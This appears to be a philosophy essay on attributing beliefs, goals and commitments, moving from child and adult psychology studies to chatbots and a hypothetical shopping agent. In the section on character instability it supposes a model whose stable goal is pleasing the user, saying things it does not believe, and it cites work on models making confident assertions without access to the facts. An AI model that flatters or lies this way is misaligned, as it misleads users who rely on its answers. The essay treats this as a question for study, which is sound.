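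These children were players themselves, so the experiment doesn't show anyone attributing a norm from outside the game. It does suggest that a child can follow a rule without applying it to everyone, and that she considers what Max has committed himself to. A simpler explanation is that the children objected because Max said he would dax and then didn't. In a later experiment, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, made the rule depend on place, so that the same act was a mistake in one location and appropriate in another. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) cite both experiments as evidence that young children quickly learn what a game requires of any player.

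Games may be a special case. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so such experiments provide limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms. If Max builds a tower instead of daxing, one could say that he has merely stopped playing. It is harder to say something similar about Ana if she eats a bacon sandwich. Still, Hardecker and Schmidt (2017) note that children say things like "This is not right" even when someone else is playing alone and the mistake doesn't affect them, so they don't talk as if they were only classifying what Max is doing.

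Three-year-olds also protest when someone destroys or throws away another person's property, according to *The emergence of human prosociality*. In a 2012 paper, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that children of this age enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but protested about harm by outsiders as well. Brandom draws a similar contrast between the necktie that a bank employee must wear and the gossip that nobody should repeat.

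### Estimating what other people and God believe

Adults' own opinions can affect their attributions in at least two ways. Ben might use his opinion as a first guess about Ana's and rely on it less as he learns more about her. His opinion would then not be part of what he was saying about her. Alternatively, his values might be part of what the attribution means, just as his own agreement is part of what he means when he says that Ana "knows" something. Their influence would then remain however much he learned about her. Stich's similarity view also makes the attributor part of the meaning, because it treats a belief report as comparing the believer with the speaker.

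In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009), Epley, Converse and colleagues compared religious believers' own views on social and ethical issues with what they thought God and other people believed. In four studies, some with nationally representative samples, participants' own views correlated more closely with their estimates of God's views than with their estimates of other people's. When two experiments changed participants' own beliefs, their estimates of God's beliefs changed similarly, while their estimates of other people's beliefs did so less consistently. In a final study, brain scans showed similar activity when participants thought about their own beliefs and God's, but different activity when they thought about another person's.

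Others have found the same correlation. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) cite a 2012 study by Ross, Lelkes and Russell as further evidence that American adults think God's views on matters such as abortion are especially close to their own. That study supports the correlation more than it supports the two experiments in which people's beliefs changed. The general observation is very old. *The faces of God in America* quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes as saying that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses.

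The results for other people fit the idea that people start with a guess and correct it with evidence. If somebody talks Ben out of his views on capital punishment, he has learned nothing new about Ana's, and he still remembers what she has said about the subject. Believers cannot watch God make choices, so they have less evidence with which to correct their guess.

But believers may also have a good reason to revise their estimate of God's opinion when they revise their own. Suppose a woman thinks God is never wrong. If she becomes convinced that capital punishment is unjust but still says God thinks it is just, she implies that God is mistaken. For her, "God believes" works much like "Ana knows", and she can't attribute the belief without sharing it. This is because of what she thinks about God, not what "believes" means, since she can still say that her neighbour believes capital punishment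 is just.

The studies of God's beliefs therefore don't separate the two explanations very well. They also lack a right answer that everyone can check, whereas a test of Ben's accuracy would compare his estimate of Ana's opinion with what she actually thinks.

### Which values belong to someone's "true self"

People's own values have a more persistent effect when they judge which of somebody's attitudes are really hers. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on this in 2014. In one, 201 liberals and conservatives read about people whose attitudes had changed, and judged whether each change had brought out the person's "true self". Participants were more likely to say it had when they approved of the change.

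Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan in advance. Participants imagined someone who was different from them in almost every way. Four changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion. Four were in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far something deep within the person had always been calling for the change. These were the averages:

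| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

(Eleven people chose "other".) The match between a participant's politics and the direction of the change accounted for 35 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 4 per cent in the original experiment. Liberals and conservatives differed less over the liberal changes, perhaps because many conservatives would welcome some of them, such as a greedy person becoming generous or a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone.

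Participants may still have been guessing, since the descriptions were short and gave them little else to go on. But it is hard to say what evidence would correct their guesses. Even after reading twenty years of a convert's diaries, a liberal and a conservative might disagree about whether her doubts or her faith expressed her deepest self. It is therefore plausible that calling something part of a person's true self is partly a way of approving of it.

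Attributing a commitment to someone is different from judging whether it reflects her true self. The descriptions told every participant what the person used to think and what she thought now, so a liberal participant had no reason to doubt that the former atheist had become religious, even if he thought her religion didn't reflect who she really was. Likewise, Ben and Ana's vegetarian friends might disagree about whether eating the bacon sandwich or feeling terrible about it at breakfast reflected the real Ana, but they could all agree that she had broken her vow.

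### The chairman who doesn't care about the environment

Knobe's best-known experiments, which began in 2003, concern intention. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* describes the story they use. A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make money. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In another version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

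Roughly 80 per cent of adults say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only about 20 per cent say he helped it intentionally, according to *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry with many other stories, and *The Dual Process model*, a recent study of the effect under mental load, calls it highly robust. It also appears in four- and five-year-olds. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) found that children show it in non-moral cases too, so moral outrage can't be the whole explanation.

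Many people have taken the asymmetry to show that judgements of good and bad are built into the ordinary concept of doing something intentionally. If so, values are clearly part of what this attribution means. But the two chairmen may differ in more than the effects of their programmes. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgement, points out that people expect one another to prevent harm. A man who says he doesn't care about causing harm therefore reveals much more about his attitude than a man who says he doesn't care about an accidental benefit. When researchers made the harmful chairman less welcoming of the side effect and the helpful chairman more welcoming of it, people judged the two actions equally intentional. When participants could choose other descriptions, they rarely said "intentionally" and instead said, equally often in both versions,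 that the chairman had knowingly brought the effect about.

On this explanation, participants use a norm as evidence about the chairman's mind. They need to know that people generally disapprove of harming the environment, but someone indifferent to that harm could draw the same conclusion from the chairman's remark. Most participants presumably disapprove of pollution, so their responses to the original story can't show whether they rely on their own norm or on one they expect the chairman to know.

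*How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* argues that even if the asymmetry belongs to the ordinary concept, philosophers would still have to ask whether that concept is rational before relying on it. The asymmetry also would not support the view that attribution requires sharing, because participants who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally attribute to him an intention that most of them would be ashamed to have.

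## Attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems

Nobody doubts that the chairman in that story has intentions of some kind, but whether an AI system has any is disputed. Suppose the host gives a chatbot the guest list for her next dinner, mentions that Ana is a vegetarian and asks for a menu. The chatbot suggests mushroom risotto and warns her that traditional Parmesan contains calf rennet. Ben reads this and says, "It knows about the rennet, and it wants Ana to be able to eat everything." Is he right, and does he have to share anything with the chatbot to say so?

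Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of existing writing, then usually train it further to produce replies that human or AI judges rate highly.

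### The case from prediction

Ben's remark helps him predict what the chatbot will do. If the host proposes panna cotta for pudding, he expects the chatbot to object to the gelatine. He couldn't work this out from the numbers inside the model. Knowing that the system picks likely words doesn't help him either, because he wants to know which words those will be. He can predict the objection immediately by treating the chatbot as something that knows what gelatine is and is trying to feed Ana.

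This is Dennett's intentional stance again. Someone could use it to argue that the chatbot really has beliefs and goals:

1. People are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to one another because this predicts behaviour better than any other method they can use.
2. The same is true of some AI systems.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and goals than behaving in ways that such attributions predict.
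4. So those AI systems have beliefs and goals in the only sense there is.

Most of the disagreement is about step three. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Recent defenders of attribution don't all use the same criterion.

Goldstein and Levinstein call the view behind the argument interpretationism. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A system can't have beliefs without desires, or vice versa. An encyclopedia contains many truths about rennet, but it doesn't do anything, so it has no desires and therefore no beliefs.

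The question is then whether a language model acts. Goldstein and Levinstein think that writing can count as acting, since a person who did everything by text could obviously have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments that Mei and colleagues published in 2024 using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the other role. GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein find more striking evidence in coding agents, language models that can use tools such as code editors and web browsers. These agents divide a job into parts, write the program, run tests and try again when a plan fails.

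Even so, they call the evidence inconclusive, because an agent's goals come from its user's instructions and nothing carries over from one session to the next. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt.

The user sets the chatbot's goal, but that doesn't seem to matter much, because a cook who makes risotto at the host's request can still want it to turn out well. Having no memory of earlier conversations doesn't rule out beliefs either, since someone who can't form new memories can still believe that there is beef in the stew. Millière's point is more worrying, because if the chatbot's tendencies conflict and a change of wording decides which prevails, no single set of beliefs and goals will predict what it does.

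In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent. They say anyone can observe that it understands and answers questions. They add that anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, and that anything that acts has intentions and goals. They do not use predictive success as their criterion, and they leave consciousness out of the discussion.

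Some people object that ChatGPT is just completing text. Cappelen and Dever reply that one could also say a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, and nobody would conclude that it was worthless. That is a good answer to the word "just", but a sceptic can reject their starting point. A pocket calculator reliably answers questions about multiplication, and few people think it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could say that the calculator doesn't understand the questions, but the sceptic doubts that ChatGPT understands them either. Cappelen and Dever also point out that people are black boxes too, and that we can easily tell they have minds without examining their neurons. This shifts the burden of proof, but the sceptic still has no explanation of how ChatGPT differs from the calculator.

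David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a generalised notion of attitudes that covers even a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its goal of changing it. Researchers can then describe an AI system's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind. In the Simons Foundation's abstract for a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Bay Area Science's version of the abstract (2026) calls language models "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

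Ben could accept this and say the chatbot quasi-knows about the rennet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Planning a dinner doesn't require an answer, but the answer would matter more if somebody asked whether the chatbot could be harmed, because on one account that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, harm depends on whether one's desires are satisfied.

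### Which character has the beliefs

The next day, the host's nephew opens the same chatbot and asks it to play Earl, a Texan barbecue cook who thinks vegetarians are missing the point of food. Earl recommends brisket, including when the nephew asks what Ana should have. Ben could predict Monday's replies by supposing that the chatbot wanted Ana to have a dinner without meat, and the nephew can predict Tuesday's by supposing that it wants everyone to eat beef. The same model produced both sets of replies, and it can hardly have both goals.

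In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests viewing a language model as a simulator that generates a set of simulacra, or characters, "in superposition". The host's opening message could begin a conversation with a cautious dietician, a jokey chef or a cheese salesman, and the model assigns some probability to what each might say next. As the model generates words, some of these characters become less likely. On this view, the concern for Ana that Ben noticed belongs to a role, and a slightly different message might have produced another.

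When an actor playing Macbeth says he sees a dagger, the audience doesn't think the actor sees one. But the actor has his own beliefs, such as where the edge of the stage is, whereas it isn't clear that anyone with beliefs is playing the chatbot's part.

Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in how someone asks a question can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability. They think it is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

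One interpretation is that each session produces a separate agent. The host's assistant and Earl can then disagree, as two dinner guests might, without either being inconsistent. The other interpretation is that a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces both performances. It gave the host a vegetarian menu and the nephew brisket because those were the answers they wanted. In that case, the model may say things it doesn't believe, and its changing answers are evidence of lying.

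These replies lead to different predictions. Suppose the host tells her assistant that she would rather use beef stock in the risotto, and hopes Ana won't notice. An agent that wants Ana to be able to eat everything should object, while one that only wants to please the host should recommend a beef stock that tastes of mushrooms. Researchers would have to try this with many wordings, since a single answer might depend on the phrasing. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research of this kind and propose testing how a model's strategies in games change with the prompt.

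The idea of separate agents is easy to abuse. If the chatbot contradicted itself halfway through Monday's conversation, a defender of the attribution could say that a new agent had taken over at that moment. If this reply were always allowed, no inconsistency would ever count against the attribution. Bennett's unity condition gives some protection, because an agent that lasts for one sentence has very few beliefs and desires to unite.

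Chalmers has considered more exactly what a user is talking to. Congdon lists four candidates from his discussion. Applied to the dinner, they look like this:

| Candidate | In the host's case | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained network that answers the host, the nephew and everyone else | It would have to hold the views of both the assistant and Earl. |
| A hardware instance | A particular set of machines running the network | Different machines may handle different parts of the host's conversation. |
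| A virtual instance | A running copy of the model, perhaps spread over several machines | It may be answering other people at the same time. |
| A thread | The series of runs that carry on the host's conversation | It may know nothing of what the host said last week. |

Chalmers chooses something like the thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. He compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers remember nothing of their outside lives while they are at work. Congdon thinks the search for a physical location fails. But how far Ben should extend his predictions depends on which candidate holds the beliefs. If the beliefs belong to the thread, he shouldn't expect a new conversation to start with any concern for Ana, unless the system has kept notes from the old one.

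*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes minds to the characters themselves. It compares chatting with a language model to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which two people sustain their characters by modelling each other's minds. It argues that, by interpretationist standards, these characters have many of the marks of minds that continue over time. It holds that a chatbot's character likewise emerges from the conversation between the model and the user, so the host would have helped create the assistant she was consulting.

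This may be too generous. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes would say about a muddy boot, but Holmes doesn't exist and so has no beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that Holmes does only what someone writes or imagines him doing, whereas Earl might do more. If the nephew lets him use a supermarket account, a real brisket will arrive, and asking what Earl was trying to achieve would help anyone who wanted to stop the next delivery.

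Shanahan also thinks that a system's abilities matter. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he points out that there is no use asking a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water. He thinks that "belief" best suits explanations of embodied creatures whose behaviour changes in response to what they find out about the world. So the need for caution in attributing beliefs gradually lessens as developers let a model see pictures, retrieve web pages or run programs, and systems that can do all of these things are now in everyday use. These systems may still be playing roles, though he suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory would narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires.

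### Looking inside a model

Researchers can look inside a model in a way that Ben can't look inside Ana's head. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to work from, with one imagined by David Lewis, who knows all the facts about a person as a physical system. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes starting from computational facts such as the network's structure, activity and history. He would like researchers to build a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win and that it is 80 per cent confident that moving its queen to f8 will achieve that goal.

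The log would have to distinguish beliefs from goals, even when they are about the same thing. If a system represents banks as often refusing loans to a certain group, it matters a great deal whether the system believes this happens or is trying to make it happen.

Some experiments have begun to examine what AI systems represent internally, though mostly with small or older models. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activity representing one square from a black tile to a white one, the model's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. The model was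 therefore using this information to choose its moves. The researchers had also left out of its training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played equally well in those games.

Results for ordinary facts are more mixed. In 2022, Meng and colleagues identified activity in a model called GPT-J that was important for producing the answer "Paris" when a prompt asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Researchers can edit a model at such a point so that it outputs "Rome" instead. The edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed it was there would. But Chalmers cites other work from 2022 showing that such changes are fragile. When a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower, though a person who thought the tower was in Rome surely would have mentioned it.

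Even a robust representation might not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that minds contain other kinds of representation, and that beliefs are distinctive because of the standards of correctness that govern them. If the stew contains beef, Ana is mistaken if she believes that it doesn't, but not if she only imagines that it doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether language models internally distinguish truth from falsehood, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the question has a full answer yet. They are more hopeful about studying a model's internal workings than about relying on behaviour, since researchers have complete access to those workings. But a representation that guides what a model says under one wording and not under another may also be too unstable to count as a belief.

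### What Ben has to share with the chatbot

Ben can attribute a goal to the chatbot without agreeing with it about anything in particular. He can see nothing wrong with meat and still attribute to the host's assistant the goal of keeping it away from Ana, and Ana can attribute to Earl the goal of feeding everybody brisket. As with the chess computer and Ana's grandmother, Ben and Ana need only some shared standards of reasoning and enough ordinary beliefs in common with the chatbot to know what it is talking about.

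Attributing beliefs and goals to a very alien AI system might be difficult. Cappelen and Dever speculate that AI systems may have thoughts with radically different contents from human thoughts. Even a system that does a familiar job can be hard to interpret. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program that turns about 100,000 numbers about a woman called Lucie into a credit score of 550, and a bank that refuses her a mortgage as a result. Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the calculation and asks what it shows about her. The bank tells her that it doesn't mean anything by itself, and she knows that she still doesn't understand.

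Chatbot users have less reason to notice when they don't understand. The model has learned from human writing, and often from people's grades of its replies, so it discusses rennet much as a well-informed person would. If Ben interpreted it as he interpreted Ana's grandmother, he would soon find most of what it said about food true and sensible.

But this agreement is weaker evidence of belief than the grandmother's was. She called the sandwich *dorva* because she could see ham in it. The chatbot may say true things about ham because people who had seen ham wrote them down. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) defends the idea that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, although it argues that the library comparison faces a separate difficulty. If the chatbot is like a library, Ben's success in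 interpreting it shows mainly that the people who wrote the original text were right about most things.

The resemblance can also hide mistakes. If Ana says she can't eat Parmesan because of the rennet, Ben assumes she would also refuse it in a sauce and would give the same answer in French. He is nearly always right because he knows what people are like. Cappelen and Dever make a similar assumption when they infer knowledge from an AI system's answers, and belief from that knowledge. They consider these inferences reasonable and would need strong evidence to give one up in a particular case. The expected connections failed in the edited GPT-J, which gave travel advice as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome but then left the tower out when describing Rome.

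That was an old model, and researchers had tampered with it. Cappelen and Dever also rightly warn against treating poor performance as proof that there is no mind, since children often give irrelevant answers or make things up. But the host needs to know whether the chatbot that warned her about the Parmesan in the risotto will also notice it in the pesto, not whether the chatbot has a mind.

Training on human text therefore makes it safer to assume that the chatbot uses "rennet" as other people do, but it can also lead users to assume that the chatbot has the rest of a human outlook. Ben can guard against this by testing what he would take for granted in a person. He can ask about the pesto, reword the question or ask it in French. If the chatbot does the shopping, he can check what it buys. Its purchases are better evidence of its goals than what it says about Ana, because it could sound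 concerned about her just by imitating how concerned people write.

Asking other users won't settle the matter. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Suppose a survey found that nine users in ten thought ChatGPT believed what it told them. That would be good evidence about the users, but any system that wrote enough like a person might get the same result, whether or not it believed anything. The figure would count for more on Mölder's view, which appeals to how competent members of a community interpret one another. But competent interpreters change their minds when they learn more, so someone who said the chatbot cared about Ana might well take it back after meeting Earl.

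## Whether an AI system can be held to a commitment

The host can find out whether the chatbot will notice Parmesan in the pesto without asking whether it is obliged to notice. Predicting what something will do isn't enough to show that it has a commitment, because Ana still had her commitment after she ate the bacon sandwich, and Ben could criticise her for eating it. If a dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle, its owner learns that it is less reliable than he thought. He may swear at it, but he wouldn't seriously say that it owed him an apology.

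An AI system can have a commitment only if people can properly criticise it for failing to meet that commitment. Perfect reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### The shopping agent

Suppose Ana uses a shopping agent, a chatbot that can place orders from her supermarket account. She tells it to buy only vegetarian food, and it replies that it will. The next week it buys the gelatine sweets. Ana could describe this in three ways:

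| Description | What the agent's reply amounted to | Evidence that would favour this description |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no commitment. | Words that raised Ana's expectations | Her instruction makes no difference to what it buys, and it agrees just as readily to opposite instructions. |
| The agent broke its commitment. | An undertaking to which Ana may hold the agent | It usually checks ingredients because of her instruction, accepts that the sweets were a mistake when she shows it the packet, and has something to answer for if it carries on. |
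| Only Ana or the provider had one. | The company's word, or a setting on Ana's own tool | The company advertises the agent as safe for vegetarians and pays refunds, or Ana knew that it couldn't read ingredients and used it anyway. |

The agent may have had no commitment while the company had one. Ana might also blame both, as a diner might blame a careless waiter and the restaurant that employs him.

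The purchase alone doesn't favour any of these descriptions. If the supermarket's website listed no ingredients, the agent was in the same position as Ana when she reached into the bowl, and may have been committed to not buying the sweets without being to blame for buying them. If the website did list gelatine, the agent may have lost track of an instruction from forty messages earlier, or given more weight to a half-price offer. Ana would have to look at what else it had considered. The purchase looks like a lapse if the agent had rejected three other brands that week because they contained gelatine, but if it had never opened a list of ingredients, its reply to her seems empty.

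The AI system's rejection of the three brands does not settle whether it has made a commitment. A filter that hides every product without a green leaf on its label would also have rejected them, and no one thinks such a filter has made a commitment.

### What the agent would have to do

Brandom's account of scorekeeping, in which each speaker records what everyone is committed and entitled to, suggests four things that the agent would have to do and the filter can't:

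1. Undertake commitments, by doing something that makes it appropriate for Ana to treat it as bound.
2. Track their consequences. "Only vegetarian food" rules out lard, gelatine and some cheeses, though Ana mentioned none of them.
3. Attribute commitments to others. The agent has to distinguish what Ana has vowed from what Ben has, and both from what the manufacturer claims on the packet.
4. Respond to challenges. When Ana objects to the sweets, it should either give a reason for buying them or withdraw the claim that they are vegetarian and put the order right.

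Researchers can test for the last three by watching what a system does. Undertaking is harder to test because it depends partly on other people. A parrot could learn to say, "I'll buy only vegetarian food," but Ana still wouldn't be entitled to complain if the shopping included meat.

Brandom discussed artificial intelligence in a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He thinks Alan Turing was right to ask whether a machine could hold a conversation. He asks whether an algorithm could combine simpler abilities, none of which require language, into the ability to talk. He doubts it, because a speaker who learns something new has to work out which other beliefs to reconsider. If the agent learns that the sweets contain gelatine, it should reconsider the marshmallows, but not the washing-up liquid. Any new fact also changes countless things in ways that don't matter. Jerry Fodor invented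 the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches it on. A sensible thinker ignores such changes, but Brandom argues that only creatures who already have a language can pick out properties like this one, so the ability to ignore the right ones can't be among the simpler abilities that make up talking.

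Language models may be a counterexample to this argument. Each step in a model's computation is arithmetic, so a model that really talked would be an example of what Brandom doubted anyone could build. He can reply that the model only seems to talk. But if it reconsiders the marshmallows and leaves the washing-up liquid alone, week after week, he needs support for this reply beyond the original argument.

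Several philosophers use Brandom's theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Ryan Simonelli argues in *Sapience without Sentience* that a system could in principle learn from text alone what follows from what, and so understand what it says, without being conscious. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend Brandom's theory of meaning for language models partly because it doesn't require first deciding whether the models have intentions. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, answers critics who think deep neural networks are too complex to count as rational agents. He argues that a system can take part in reasoning if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons.

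A system might know everything that follows from "I'll buy only vegetarian food" without having committed itself by producing the sentence, just as a contract lawyer can know what follows from a contract she hasn't signed.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

The agent's reply was something like a promise. The agent might also have told Ana, "These sweets are vegetarian," which looks like an assertion. Many philosophers think that asserting something also commits the speaker to something. In John MacFarlane's version, which Cappelen and Dever quote, a speaker who asserts something commits to withdrawing it if somebody shows that it is untrue.

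Other theories define assertion by the norms that govern it, by its effects or by its causes. If its effects define it, the agent probably made an assertion, since Ana ended up believing that the sweets were vegetarian. If its causes define it, the answer depends on whether something like a belief or an intention produced the words. Cappelen and Dever propose checking whether a machine-learning system could satisfy each of these theories, but they don't do so themselves. One of them doubts that assertion is a useful category, while the other is sympathetic to the view that applying a property to a thing already involves taking a stand on it. They predict that the existing theories will turn out to be too centred on human beings.

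The most radical objection is that the agent didn't say anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the idea that a model's words could get their meaning through deference to people who do have such intentions. On their view, Ana read a promise into the reply, as she might into marks left by the tide on a beach.

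*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also argues that present models do not assert anything, because they are not cooperative partners in conversation. But it warns against drawing too much from the definition of assertion alone. If asserting requires believing and intending, and a chatbot does neither, people could call its output "quasi-assertion" and might still learn from it in much the same way. The beliefs behind an ordinary assertion may make no difference to how a listener gets knowledge from it. One example in this debate is an airport announcement that a flight leaves from gate 12. Passengers will walk to that gate whether the announcement comes from an employee or a computer.

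The airport example is less helpful for deciding who is committed. If the flight leaves from gate 40, the passengers will complain to the airline or the airport, whether or not a person made the announcement.

Some critics assume that chatbots do make assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that states, "The meeting is at 3 PM," without access to a calendar. The article holds that asserting something carries a commitment to being in a position to know it, and that models trained on people's ratings keep making assertions without such access. This is a serious complaint, but it applies only if the model is subject to the norm it is accused of breaking. Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't also accuse the model of asserting things irresponsibly, and would have to blame whoever set it up to answer questions about meetings without giving it access to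 the calendar.

### Conforming to a norm and participating in it

The filter with the green leaf never breaks Ana's rule, as long as the labels are right. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, would say that it conforms to a norm without participating in it. His example is a program that captions pictures. Given a picture of a tiger, it produces "there is a tiger", and in that sense it gets things right. A person who says the same thing treats "tiger" as the word one ought to use for tigers, and can give that as a reason.

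People can dispute such a norm by denying that it applies, as when somebody points out that the animal has spots and is therefore a leopard, or by denying its authority and asking, "Says who?" Schlangen thinks that both kinds of dispute are a normal part of using language. He cites a 1986 study by Golinkoff in which about half of small children's attempts to communicate led to some repair of a misunderstanding. Such disputes can also reach the courts, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes.

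Ana and her agent could have a dispute like the one about tomatoes. Suppose the agent defends the sweets by saying that gelatine is a processed protein, not meat, and Ana answers that vegetarians count anything from a slaughtered animal as meat. If the agent then says that some people who call themselves vegetarians eat gelatine, and asks which rule she wants it to follow, it is doing a fair amount of what Schlangen describes.

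He was writing about systems of 2022, which had little ability to do this. Today's chatbots can argue about definitions for as long as anyone wants, which removes part of his case. But he also says that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" of the systems they deploy, because a system can't suffer the consequences, and this argument applies however well the system converses. For example, the agent loses nothing if Ana wins the argument about gelatine.

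Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes this the centre of his argument. He holds that when a person talks with a language model, the person does all the scorekeeping. The model produces sentences that the person can treat as claims, reasons or excuses, but it doesn't treat anybody as committed to anything. He gives three conditions that make the exchange one-sided:

- Only the person enforces standards of correctness.
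- Only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on the output.
- The output has no standing until people take it up. If nobody reads it, it doesn't count as a move in a conversation at all.

Fenoglio thinks that better models would not change any of this, only make it easier to forget. In some experiments, models describe their own learned tendencies, sometimes correctly. He argues that such reports show a causal connection between a model's internal states and its words, but not that the model is committed to what it says. His test is whether others can challenge a speaker, sanction it and make it bear the consequences when it loses an entitlement. He says no behaviour could pass this test, because the test concerns a speaker's position in a practice. He also denies that models create norms when they settle on shared conventions among themselves.

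This captures something that the behavioural tests leave out, since the parrot lacks more than the ability to shop. But the argument for excluding AI systems is weaker than the argument for the test. Fenoglio relies on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, which he takes to show that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule. The same is true of Ana. Considered in isolation, she makes noises and avoids stew, and she has a commitment because she lives among people who hold her to it. If her commitment depends on how others treat her, then how people treat shopping agents matters too. Fenoglio would call it a mistake to treat a shopping agent as bound, but he needs to explain why it is a mistake for the agent and not for Ana.

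Fenoglio's explanation is that the practice must be reciprocal, and that an agent with nothing at stake can't be held to account in turn. That seems true of Ana's agent now, but it is true because of how companies have set these systems up. Fenoglio leaves open whether an artificial system could pass his test under future institutional arrangements. He may be right that the one-sidedness doesn't depend on a system's abilities, but it could still depend on the law.

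### Whether training counts as a sanction

Developers already train models to avoid replies that people rate badly, which resembles holding the models to account. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can make assertions only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. They think some language models, which developers have tuned to be correct, meet this condition.

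*Chatting with Bots* replies with the example of a thermometer that has a button people can push when a reading is wrong. The thermometer satisfies the conditions that are supposed to make sanctions possible, yet it is hard to believe that it asserts anything or that anyone punishes it by pushing the button.

The details of training make the comparison look fair. In the common method that Arai and Tsugawa set out, people compare two replies to the same message, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score. They adjust it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

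loss = −ln σ(score of preferred reply − score of other reply)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose customers have complained about gelatine sweets, and the raters prefer a reply that admits the mistake to one that insists the sweets are fine. If the reward model gives the admission 2 points and the denial 1, then σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, then σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the scores towards the raters' preferences. The developers then train the chatbot itself to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for behaving too differently from before.

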